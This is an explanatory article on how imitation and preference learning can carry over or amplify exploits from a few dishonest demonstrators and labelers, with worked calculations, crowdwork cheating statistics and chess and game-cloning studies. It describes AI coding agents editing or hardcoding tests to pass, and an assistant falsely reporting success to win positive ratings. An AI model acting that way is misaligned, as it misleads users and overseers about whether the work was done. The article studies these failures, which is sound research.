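# Whether imitation and preference learning inherit the exploits of minority human demonstrators

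## What does it mean for a model to inherit an exploit from a few of its teachers?

Imitation learning and preference learning are two ways to train an AI model on human behavior. In imitation learning, the model learns to predict what people did in a given situation, and then acts the same way. In preference learning, people compare outputs, and training pushes the model toward the kind they rated higher. Chatbot developers commonly use both, one after the other. Some of the people who supply the data cheat, guess or lie, and a model trained on everyone's data may pick up their habits.

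Suppose a company records programmers fixing bugs. Each task comes with a test, a short program that checks whether the repaired code gives the right answer, and the company keeps the 10,000 sessions that end with the test passing. In 9,800 of them, the programmer fixed the bug. In the other 200, the programmer changed the test's expected answer to match the broken code's output, and the company recorded these as successes too.

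A model trained on these sessions might never edit a test file, because 200 sessions are too few to matter. It might edit the test about one time in fifty, as the programmers did. It might edit tests far more often, particularly if a later round of training rewards it for passing them. Or it might fix the easy bugs and edit the tests for the hard ones, so that its average behavior hardly looks different.

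AI coding agents sometimes behave like this. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set up programming problems in which an agent could easily edit the testing files or hardcode the test cases, and they found widely used agents cheating outright. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls editing the tests "test-oracle tampering". Neither paper identifies where the behavior comes from. An agent can copy it from people or discover it during training that rewards passing tests.

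The programmers in this case are demonstrators, people whose recorded actions or written answers a model learns to copy. If the company had instead asked people to judge finished repairs, those people would be labelers, whether they were paid staff or users clicking a thumbs-up. Editing the test is an exploit, meaning behavior that earns credit under the rule used to judge it but defeats the rule's purpose. An exploiter is a demonstrator who uses exploits or a labeler who rewards them. The minority share (2% here) is a fraction of the data, not of the people. The difference matters because editing a test is quicker than fixing a bug, so a handful of programmers paid by the task could have produced all 200 sessions.

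The passing test is a proxy reward, the score that training actually uses. The true reward would measure whether the bug is gone. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of large coding tasks, estimates the distance between them by letting agents work against visible tests and then running held-out tests on the result. (Held-out tests are still a proxy, only one that the agent had no chance to game directly.)

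### Copying actions and predicting preferences

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace to the late 1980s. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the procedure. The trainer takes the recorded episodes, an episode being one complete attempt at a task, and cuts them into single steps. Each step is a pair: a situation s, such as the code and error message on the screen, and the action a that the demonstrator took. The model is a policy, written π, which gives every possible action a probability in each situation. Training tries to make a number called the loss small, and for each pair that number is

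loss = −ln π(a | s)

or minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the demonstrator did. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.02 costs 3.9, and certainty costs nothing. Training adjusts the policy little by little to bring down the average over all pairs. Developers of language models use the same loss on written answers and call the procedure supervised fine-tuning.

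The formula ignores whether the action was any good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, object that standard methods treat all demonstrators as alike and so absorb the weaknesses of the worse ones. In the bug-fixing case, suppose the policy cannot tell in advance which sessions will go bad and must use one probability q of heading for the test file. Its average loss is −0.98 ln(1 − q) − 0.02 ln q, which is smallest at q = 0.02. So a policy that fits the data perfectly and samples actions from its own probabilities cheats exactly as often as the programmers did. Real policies fit imperfectly. Developers also tend to lower the temperature, a sampling setting that makes a model favor its most probable option more strongly, and at the lowest setting the policy always picks the 98% option.

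Preference learning starts from comparisons. A labeler sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and picks one. The usual account of that choice, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality score r, its reward, and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and an answer whose reward is 2.2 higher is preferred 90% of the time. Developers train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If nine labels in ten favor a real fix over an edited test, the fitted gap between their scores is about 2.2, compared with 0.85 if only seven in ten do.

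Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula assumes all labelers share one preference mechanism. Nine honest labelers and one saboteur produce the same fitted reward gap as ten honest labelers who each err one time in ten. Once the labels are pooled, nobody can tell from the reward model which group produced them.

The reward model then stands in for the labelers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) raises the probability of answers that score well. Unrestrained, this can go wrong, because the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, typically the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Training then maximizes

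average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π / π₀) over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new policy favors answers that the old one almost never gave. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026), most implementations use this penalty.

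The best possible policy under that objective has an exact form. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times the exponential of the reward divided by β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this in a few lines, using little more than the fact that KL is never negative. Dividing the right-hand side by its total Z gives a distribution π\* whose probabilities sum to one. The objective then rearranges to β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the KL is zero, which happens only if π equals π\*. Control theorists had this result years before language-model researchers, who in Dymetman's account largely rediscovered it. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula shows the direction in which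 training pushes the model.

Suppose that on a hard bug the starting policy fixes the code 8% of the time, edits the test 2% of the time and fails the other 90%. A passing test earns a reward of 1, a failing one earns 0, and β is 0.2. The new policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by e^5, about 148, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. It fixes the code 75% of the time, edits the test 19% and fails 6%. The exploit is now more than nine times as common, even though it earns the same reward as an honest fix and there are still four fixes for every edited test. If the exploit instead earns 1.5 and the fix earns 1, perhaps because an edited test makes for a shorter change that labelers find tidy, the exploit's share rises to 74%.

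The multiplication also means that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces, so an exploit with a one-in-a-billion chance is unlikely ever to be rewarded. A few demonstrators can raise that chance to one in fifty. This seems to be why a small share of bad demonstrations can matter even when cloning alone would keep the exploit rare.

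Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which substitutes the formula for the best policy into the Bradley-Terry model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that this method still assumes a single hidden score explains everyone's choices.

### Suppression, proportional reproduction and amplification

A trained policy suppresses an exploit if it uses the exploit less often than the demonstrators did, reproduces it proportionally if it does so about as often, and amplifies it if it does so more often. If the demonstrators edited tests in 2% of episodes, a policy that edits them in 0.1% has suppressed the exploit, and one that edits them in 19% has amplified it. Labelers' judgments contain no exploits to count, so the baseline for preference learning is still the demonstrators' rate, or the starting policy's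 rate if there were no demonstrators.

The same three possibilities arise in research on social and cognitive bias. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that each stage of training could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias in the data, and that hardly anyone has measured this across the whole pipeline. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes generative models as over-representing the majority, so that their text loses less common views, which suggests suppression. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) suggests amplification, since it finds that models typically exaggerate the biases of the people behind their data.

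These two findings conflict less than they appear to, because cognitive distortions are mostly shared by many people, and a model that leans toward the majority would exaggerate those while losing whatever only a few people do. Neither finding settles what happens to an exploit that is rare but scores well. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) comes closer to a general condition, reporting that how much a model amplifies a bias depends closely on whether its outputs behave like samples from the training distribution. The calculation that gave q = 0.02 assumed that they do.

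Whether a model exploits more often than its teachers can also depend on whether we count steps or episodes. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with its own opportunity to cheat, and 2% of demonstrators cheat at every step while the others never do. Exploits then make up 2% of the steps, and 2% of the episodes contain one. A policy that imitates these demonstrators but sees only the current step will also cheat at 2% of steps, but its cheating will be spread across many episodes. The chance that it completes all 50 steps without cheating is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so about 64% of its episodes contain at least one exploit. A policy that sees the whole episode so far could avoid this, because a run of honest steps is good evidence that the demonstrator is honest, but we have to measure whether a given model uses that evidence.

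Splitting episodes into steps also changes how much each session counts. If editing a test takes 3 steps and a real repair takes 40, the 200 bad sessions supply only 600 of 392,600 steps, or 0.15%. When programmers choose between opening the buggy file and opening the test, the split is still 98 to 2. But once someone has started rewriting the expected answer, nearly every recorded continuation comes from an exploiter. Santana describes the general problem, in which a policy's small errors carry it into situations that the demonstrators rarely visited, and its performance then worsens. With an exploit, the few demonstrations in those situations are nearly all of cheating.

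Counting per episode, or per answer for a chatbot, therefore seems better. A falsified test spoils a repair however many honest steps surround it. Counting this way also suits the usual form of preference learning, where, as Lambert explains, a whole answer counts as one action and receives one reward. The two counts differ again for agents that work over many turns.

### Four kinds of minority

A bored crowdworker, a troll and an expert cheat can each contribute 2% of a dataset and affect a model quite differently. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) separates two sources of bad data, a worker's skill and a worker's intention. It places skill and task difficulty on one scale. When the difficulty exceeds the skill, the worker guesses, honest or not. Otherwise, an honest worker tries to answer correctly and an adversary picks at random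 among the wrong answers. Lazy workers are assigned a skill so low that they guess on every task. The scheme is useful, but it leaves out the capable worker who wants the credit and does not care about the task.

Skilled exploiters score well on the proxy reward, so a search for low scorers will miss them. They include the programmers who edited the tests and, more innocently, players of the dungeon game NetHack who quit and restart until they get a favorable character. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), a collection of recorded human games, removed such false starts by excluding games of under ten turns that ended with the player quitting or escaping. The game that the player finally kept, with the favorable character, would still get through that filter.

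Careless workers want to finish, and *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) describes them as guessing at random or giving the same answer to every task. Random guesses pull the fitted Bradley-Terry gap toward zero, which weakens the reward signal without favoring any exploit. Constant answers can introduce a specific bias, such as teaching a reward model to favor whichever option came first. Labels can also be empty for reasons other than inattention. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions about values without holding any opinion on them, and that the resulting inconsistency is biased in particular directions. Collecting more labels would not average out that bias.

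Hostile labelers want to make the model worse. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes them from workers who make no effort, and treats collusion as an especially hard case because many methods of combining labels assume that people make errors independently. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) describes several kinds of trolls among chatbot users who supply both the messages and the safety labels. Some flip their labels, some mark everything safe, and a "gaslight troll" sends only unsafe messages and marks them safe. Trolls typically mislabel only part of the time, so any single label is poor evidence about the person who gave it.

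*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines gameable users as those whom a model can influence, by harmful means, to give positive feedback. These users mean no harm. They may enjoy agreement too much, rate an answer before its bad effects arrive, or be unable to see what the model did. In one of the paper's simulated situations, a booking assistant's tool fails out of the user's sight. If the assistant reports success, the user has every reason to click thumbs-up. The paper also lists deliberate sabotage as a source of bad feedback, but unlike saboteurs, gameable users don't know what their ratings will encourage. They also don't supply the exploit. The model comes up with the false report and their ratings reinforce it, so a search of the data for dishonest people would find nobody.

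## How common are cheaters and trolls among the people who supply training data?

There seems to be no public figure for how many of the people who write and rate answers for AI companies cheat. Reporters have found individual cases, and researchers have counted one kind of cheating, handing the work to a chatbot, on websites where they recruit people for surveys and experiments. In the largest count, about 1% of submissions involved AI help, but smaller counts range from zero to over 80%, depending mostly on the task and the website.

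### Contractors who train commercial models

Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. According to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several ChatGPT answers. These contractors are labelers, and OpenAI wants a human opinion from them.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports that the contractors' rules forbid them to use AI. Two of the contractors interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for doing so, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so a hundred dismissals would probably seem like "tons" but would be less than 1% of the group. Mercor, a company that hires contractors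 for this work, told 404 Media that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI, but did not say how many people it has removed. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some contractors also used AI to rate the outputs of AI models.

New Scientist investigated the same practice in mid-2026. According to an Albanian summary of its findings, Benja (2026), *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, many of the people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots for their tasks, against company rules. Interviews with people willing to talk to a reporter cannot establish what share of these workers do this.

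The companies' own counts of dismissals would not show how common cheating is either. In the projects Cox describes, reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are instructed not to use detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell contractors what gave them away. Methods like these catch people who paste AI output carelessly but miss those who edit it first, and they may also lead to the dismissal of some honest workers.

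Cox also spoke to someone who had worked on models for several AI companies. This person sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. So hostile labelers exist in paid work, though we can't tell from one interview how many there are. The saboteur doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. Whether that is right depends on how a developer combines the ratings.

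Careless work is probably much more common than sabotage. In a survey of 160 US data workers, reported in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those whose employers set an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. This is a union's survey, and it measures pressure rather than cheating, but workers who guess because they have run out of time produce much the same labels as workers who don't try.

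A company may not know who is doing the work. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade worker accounts, mostly for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so someone in Kenya can earn more by working through a Canadian's account and splitting the money. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members, and one dealer claimed to get ten false accounts a day. Those numbers are somewhat doubtful, since the reporters paid another dealer $100 for an account that never arrived. A false account also doesn't imply bad data, because the person using it may be good at mathematics and do the job honestly.

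### Counts from research platforms

Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific are websites where researchers pay people small sums for short tasks. The first well-known estimate of chatbot use there comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). In June 2023, the researchers offered Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to condense a medical abstract to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries, taken from an earlier study, from ones they had generated with ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It marked 15 as AI-written at a strict threshold and 21 at a looser one, which gives the often-quoted range of 33% to 46%. With so few summaries, statistical uncertainty widens that range to between 20% and 61%. The researchers chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots, which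 also gave workers a reason to use one.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), found that about a third of 161 Prolific workers used AI for the same kind of task. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, directly asking them not to use AI and showing the text as an image together cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

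CloudResearch, which runs a competing platform called Connect, reported considerably less AI use than other studies had. In *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?*, Jaffe describes giving one survey to three groups of the company's workers. Telling people not to use AI reduced its use only "somewhat", while warning them that their work could be rejected reduced it to 1 person in 100. Jaffe gives no figures for the other two groups, acknowledges that the detection tools were not foolproof, and works for CloudResearch, which sells access to these workers.

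The platform seems to matter a great deal. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, admitting only workers with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI. When they asked another 50 Prolific workers not to use AI, they flagged nobody. They couldn't check who had really used a chatbot, though, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers who said they had may have been clicking at random.

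The best measurement so far uses workers' own records instead of guessing from the text. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) took ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers and matched them by time with records of submitted work that the workers donated in a separate study. A language model judged that ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.0%) between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise over the period. In 40% of those cases the worker had consulted ChatGPT only once during the task, so the share of individual answers that came from AI is probably even smaller.

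All 408 people used ChatGPT at least weekly, which should raise the 1% figure. But about three quarters of them also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have, and that should lower it. The researchers also usually did not know each study's rules, so some of the AI help counted in the 1% may have been allowed.

The estimates of 1% and one third can both be right, because a chatbot saves a lot of effort on a summary and very little on a page of multiple-choice questions, and most of what Prolific workers do is not summarizing. Sehgal and colleagues also found that AI help was more likely in tasks that took longer or paid better. Contractors for AI companies often do long and relatively well-paid tasks, so 1% may be too low for them, although they also face closer supervision, which should reduce their use of AI.

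Workers on Prolific who used AI had little risk of being caught. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. They approved all 60 submissions in which the instructions the worker showed ChatGPT explicitly prohibited AI. A good approval record is therefore almost no evidence that a worker did the work unaided. Restricting the task to ratings or choices doesn't help either, because about half of the assisted submissions involved answers of that kind, and Prolific's AI detector checks only free text.

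### Users of public chatbots

People who chat with a public bot can also supply training data, and they have no pay to lose if they misbehave. The main data on them come from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* used these conversations to test ways of detecting trolls. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

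These figures count messages, so we can't tell from them how many users were trolls. A few people could have sent most of the abuse, or many could have sent one insult each. Most of the poor messages weren't rude but had other faults, such as being off topic or making no sense. Rude messages aren't necessarily sabotage either, since someone can swear at a bot and still rate its answers honestly. Members of the public also came to BlenderBot 3 to try out a new chatbot, and some must have wanted to try to break it. People who use an assistant for work presumably behave better.

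### How a few people can supply much of the data

In the ChatGPT histories, 68% of the workers had used AI on at least one submission, but only 1% of submissions were AI-assisted. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Three quantities connect a share of people to a share of data. Let p be the fraction of people who ever use an exploit, k the number of items each of them submits for every item from anyone else, and f the fraction of their items that contain the exploit. The exploit's share of the data is then

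f × pk / (pk + 1 − p)

For the 21 heaviest users, p is 0.05. Working backwards from the published figures gives a k of about 2.4 and an f of about 0.055. These workers supplied about 12% of all submissions but used ChatGPT on only about one in eighteen of them, or 0.64% of the total. If they had used it every time, the figure would have been 12%. So when people cheat only occasionally, the minority share, which counts everything exploiters submit, can greatly overstate how much of the data contains the exploit.

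Commercial projects could be more lopsided than this. If 1% of contractors work full time, cheat on everything and each submit twenty times as much as each of the others, they contribute 17% of the data. Cheating might itself raise k by saving time, but the evidence for chatbot use is mixed. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, workers who admitted using AI finished 22% faster than the rest. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected users took about ten minutes and the others about six, but the difference could have been due to chance. Sehgal and colleagues found no link between AI help and how many submissions a worker made per day.

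The trade in accounts makes heavy contributors harder to identify. One man, who told AlgorithmWatch that he managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. In a count of accounts, his team would have looked like 40 unrelated contributors, each with a modest output, and a limit on the work per account would hardly have restrained it. Xu and Malkin may have found something similar on Mechanical Turk, where 41% of their participants had closely related internet addresses.

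### What a model learns from pasted chatbot text

Workers who paste from a chatbot exploit the task by getting paid for a human answer without giving one. A model trained on the pasted answer does not learn this exploit, because the dataset doesn't record how the worker got the answer. Behavior cloning can only teach the model to write like the chatbot. But when a programmer cheats by editing a test, the edit itself is in the data, so the model learns to predict it. The same would apply to pasting if the data included recordings of the worker's whole screen, because switching to the chatbot window would then be one of the actions to copy.

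As an attention check, Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 respondents suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 did so. The suspected users also wrote longer answers to a question about drone data, with a median of 31 words against 12, and their answers were more alike. A developer who paid people for such answers and trained a model on enough of them would presumably make the model wordier and more predictable.

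When a worker has a chatbot do the rating, the reward model learns to predict the chatbot's choices instead of the worker's. Those choices may be close to what people want on factual questions but far from it on matters of taste. More than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included AI answers to subjective or personal questions.

Pasted text can also look better than honest work. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, the summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written kept 40% of the important keywords from the original abstract, compared with 31% for the human ones. Earlier research found that this measure tracks human judgments of quality. A developer who keeps only the best-scoring answers could therefore end up with a larger share of chatbot text than the workers submitted.

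None of these studies counts the people who game the task itself, such as programmers who edit tests. They could be more or less common than people who paste chatbot answers. A programmer can submit an honest repair written by a chatbot, or change a test's expected answer by hand without ever having used one.

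## Does a model that only copies people reproduce the minority or outvote it?

A model that copied people perfectly would use an exploit in any one situation as often as the recorded people did there, so we could work out how often it would cheat if we knew how much of the dataset came from exploiters. Developers can usually lower that rate by sampling at a low temperature, which favors the most common action. This fails where exploiters are the majority, or where they all do the same thing while honest people differ, and exploits tend to create both conditions. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on data from people known to have cheated. The evidence comes from calculation, simulated experts, and models of game players whose honesty nobody checked.

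### The average that a copy learns

Suppose demonstrator i supplied a fraction w_i(s) of the recorded steps in state s, and takes action a there with probability π_i(a | s). Then action a makes up a fraction

m(a | s) = Σ_i w_i(s) π_i(a | s)

of the data in that state. The average behavior-cloning loss there is

−Σ_a m(a | s) ln π(a | s) = entropy of m + KL(m ‖ π)

The entropy, −Σ m ln m, measures how much the recorded actions vary, and training cannot change it. The KL term is smallest when π equals m, so m is the policy with the lowest loss. It is the average of the demonstrators' policies, weighted by how much data each of them supplied in that state. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same weighted average.

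The weights vary from state to state. We can read w_i(s) as the probability that a step drawn at random from state s came from demonstrator i, so exploiters get more weight in states with details that are more common in their sessions. If exploiters mostly work at night and the screen shows a clock, an ideal copy will cheat more often at night.

All this assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to treat every state separately. A real network has seen most states once or never, so it generalizes from states that look similar, and a habit learned in one situation can carry over to another.

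### Fifty chances to cheat

A hypothetical task passes through 50 states, each with an opportunity to cheat. In every state, 3% of the data comes from exploiters, who always cheat, and the rest comes from people who never do.

As in the earlier example with 2% exploiters, a policy that sees only the current state spreads its exploits over many episodes. It exploits at 3% of steps, so 78% of its episodes (1 − 0.97^50) contain at least one exploit, compared with 3% of the human episodes. Both average 1.5 exploits per episode, but the human exploits come in blocks of 50, while a typical bad episode from the copy contains one or two. If one exploit is enough to ruin an episode, the copy ruins episodes 26 times as often as the humans do.

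Lowering the temperature makes the exploit much rarer at each step. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling. The exploit's 0.03 becomes 0.0009, the honest action's 0.97 becomes 0.9409, and after rescaling the exploit has a probability of about 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of what it was. Over 50 states, that still gives at least one exploit in about 5% of episodes, which is slightly more than the people produced. The temperature has to go below about 0.47 before the copy cheats in fewer episodes than they did.

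A policy that sees its own history, by contrast, cheats in 3% of episodes and cheats 50 times in each. It has no history in the first state, so it exploits there 3% of the time. Its first action then determines the rest of the episode, because every recorded episode that began with an exploit continued with exploits to the end, and every one that began honestly stayed honest. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces cheating to about 0.1% of episodes. The temperature affects only the first choice here, since the later probabilities are all zero or one.

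| | Steps with an exploit | Episodes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 3% | 3% |
| Copy without memory, temperature 1 | 3% | 78% |
| Copy without memory, temperature 0.5 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Copy with memory, temperature 1 | 3% | 3% |
| Copy with memory, temperature 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Memory looks much safer in this table, but with memory, a low temperature makes a copy that has exploited once more likely to do it again. Suppose the exploiters use the exploit in 80% of states instead of all of them. After the copy's first exploit, its chance of exploiting again is 80%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises that to 94%. The low temperature still makes the copy less likely to start exploiting, but it makes things worse if the history already contains an exploit, for instance because the copy took over a half-finished job from somebody who had cheated.

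Language models have this kind of memory, since their input includes the conversation or session so far, but the calculation assumes they use it perfectly.

### Low temperature as a vote

The case for outvoting comes mainly from chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. They first proved that ordinary sampling is not enough. If every demonstrator supplies an equal share of the data in every state, the model's expected score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's score.

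At a temperature near zero, the most popular action always wins, and Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote among the demonstrators. Strictly it is a plurality vote, since the winner needs more support than any rival but may have far less than half. They proved that if a policy that always follows the vote beats the best demonstrator, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature. (Their formula applies the temperature to the probabilities, whereas the usual one applies it to their logarithms. The two agree at the limit of zero but would give different numbers in the 50-state example.)

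They then trained small language models on games played between January and October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. The training data contained only each game's moves and result, not the rules or pictures of the board. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and a third from players rated up to 1500. A chess rating is a number that rises as a player beats stronger opponents. The researchers measured each model's own rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program.

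At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but at a temperature of 1 they did not. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature added about two percentage points to the 1000 model's chance of winning on average, but more than five in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in their own way.

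The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked variety. In positions that had occurred more than 100 times, they found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. In their account, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' remaining mistakes are more alike, so a vote doesn't remove them.

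### Why exploits are harder to outvote than blunders

Abreu and colleagues used simulated experts to show that a model can learn the right answer even when few experts know it, provided the experts' errors are independent. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert a random fraction of them, and replaced the rest with random falsehoods. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs written by these simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, because about 20 experts agree on the right answer to any given question while the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

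The same arithmetic can favor an exploit. Suppose a hard bug has 40 equally popular honest repairs, and the 3% of programmers who cheat all edit the test in the same way. Honest programmers outnumber cheaters 32 to 1, but they are divided among 40 repairs, so each repair has only about 2.4% of the data and the edited test, with 3%, is the most common single answer. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, a model that copies these programmers cheats 3.7% of the time. It cheats 17% of the time at 0.1 and always cheats at zero.

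This overstates the danger for language models, which choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with the temperature applied to each choice separately. If all 40 honest repairs begin by opening the buggy file and the exploit begins differently, the honest programmers' combined 97% easily outvotes the exploit at that first step. An exploit that looks like honest work until the last moment is harder to outvote than one that requires an unusual first step.

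Exploiters are likely to agree with each other because they want the same credit, and the easiest way to get it is often the same for everyone. They can also learn tricks from one another. A blunder earns no credit that would lead other people to repeat it. So a minority of exploiters breaks the condition that made voting work in chess, even if exploits are no more common in the data than blunders.

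Abreu and colleagues recognize that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, and they describe another way for a copy to do well. If experts write mostly about what they know, they supply most of the data on their own subjects, and the weighted average leans toward them there. With two demonstrators a and b, the copy can beat the better one at a temperature of 1 only if

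average over states of (r_a − r_b)(w_a − w_b) > 0

where r is each demonstrator's expected score in a state and w is their share of the data in it. In words, whoever is better in a state must tend to supply more of its data. In the experiments, simulated experts who each knew just 1% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of them and they kept to their own subjects.

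The condition can easily fail when some demonstrators are exploiters. An honest programmer earns more true reward than an exploiter on tasks with an easily edited test, but the exploiter finishes those tasks fastest. If the company pays by the task, the exploiter has an incentive to do more of these tasks. The mechanism that makes a model answer legal questions like a lawyer would then make it handle test files as an exploiter does. Estimating each person's skill could correct the weights, if the estimation method can separate cheating from competence.

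### States that only exploiters reach

Exploiters are the majority in some states, because people rarely reach those states unless they are cheating. Suppose that in 300 of 10,000 recorded sessions, the programmer opens the test file and goes to the expected answer. In 200 of those sessions the programmer changes the answer to match the broken code's output, and in the other 100 the programmer reads it and leaves. A model that copies this data would choose the exploit in that state with a probability of two thirds at a temperature of 1, 80% at a temperature of 0.5, and 100% at a temperature of zero.

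A low temperature still makes the copy less likely to open the test file on its own initiative. If we treat opening it as a single choice made in 3% of sessions, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But the copy may also open the file because a user asks it to check whether the test is right, or by mistake.

Mistakes of this sort are hard to avoid, because a cloned policy's small errors lead it into unfamiliar states, where it makes more errors. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) proves an upper limit on how far the states a policy visits can drift from those in the demonstrations. The limit adds up the mismatch between the policy's actions and the demonstrators' at each step, weighted by the number of steps still to go. In a 50-step task, a mismatch at the first step counts 50 times as much as one at the last.

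Their work concerns robots and does not discuss cheating. But it suggests that an early mistake is the most likely way for a model that otherwise copies honest demonstrators to reach states found in the exploiters' data. The mistake may not itself be an exploit, and it would barely change an average over all states.

### Copies of real game players

Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent on 95 hours of play from public servers of the shooting game Counter-Strike. The agent learned to predict players' key presses and mouse movements from the screen. It also picked up habits that had little to do with winning. It sometimes fired at chickens or "bunnyhopped" (jumped repeatedly while running). Neither habit is an exploit in the sense used here, but they show that a model trained only to copy can reproduce some players' quirks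 without being rewarded for them. Pearce and Zhu do not report how often the players or the agent did these things, so we can't tell whether the agent matched the players' rate.

A temperature low enough to remove a rare bad habit can also remove actions that are rare but necessary. The agent made 16 decisions a second, and human players are not firing, jumping or reloading at most of those moments, so the probability of each of these actions seldom passed 50%. If the agent had always taken the most probable option, it would hardly ever have fired its gun. Pearce and Zhu therefore had it sample these three actions from their probabilities and take the most probable option only for walking and aiming. This sampling is probably why the bunnyhopping survived.

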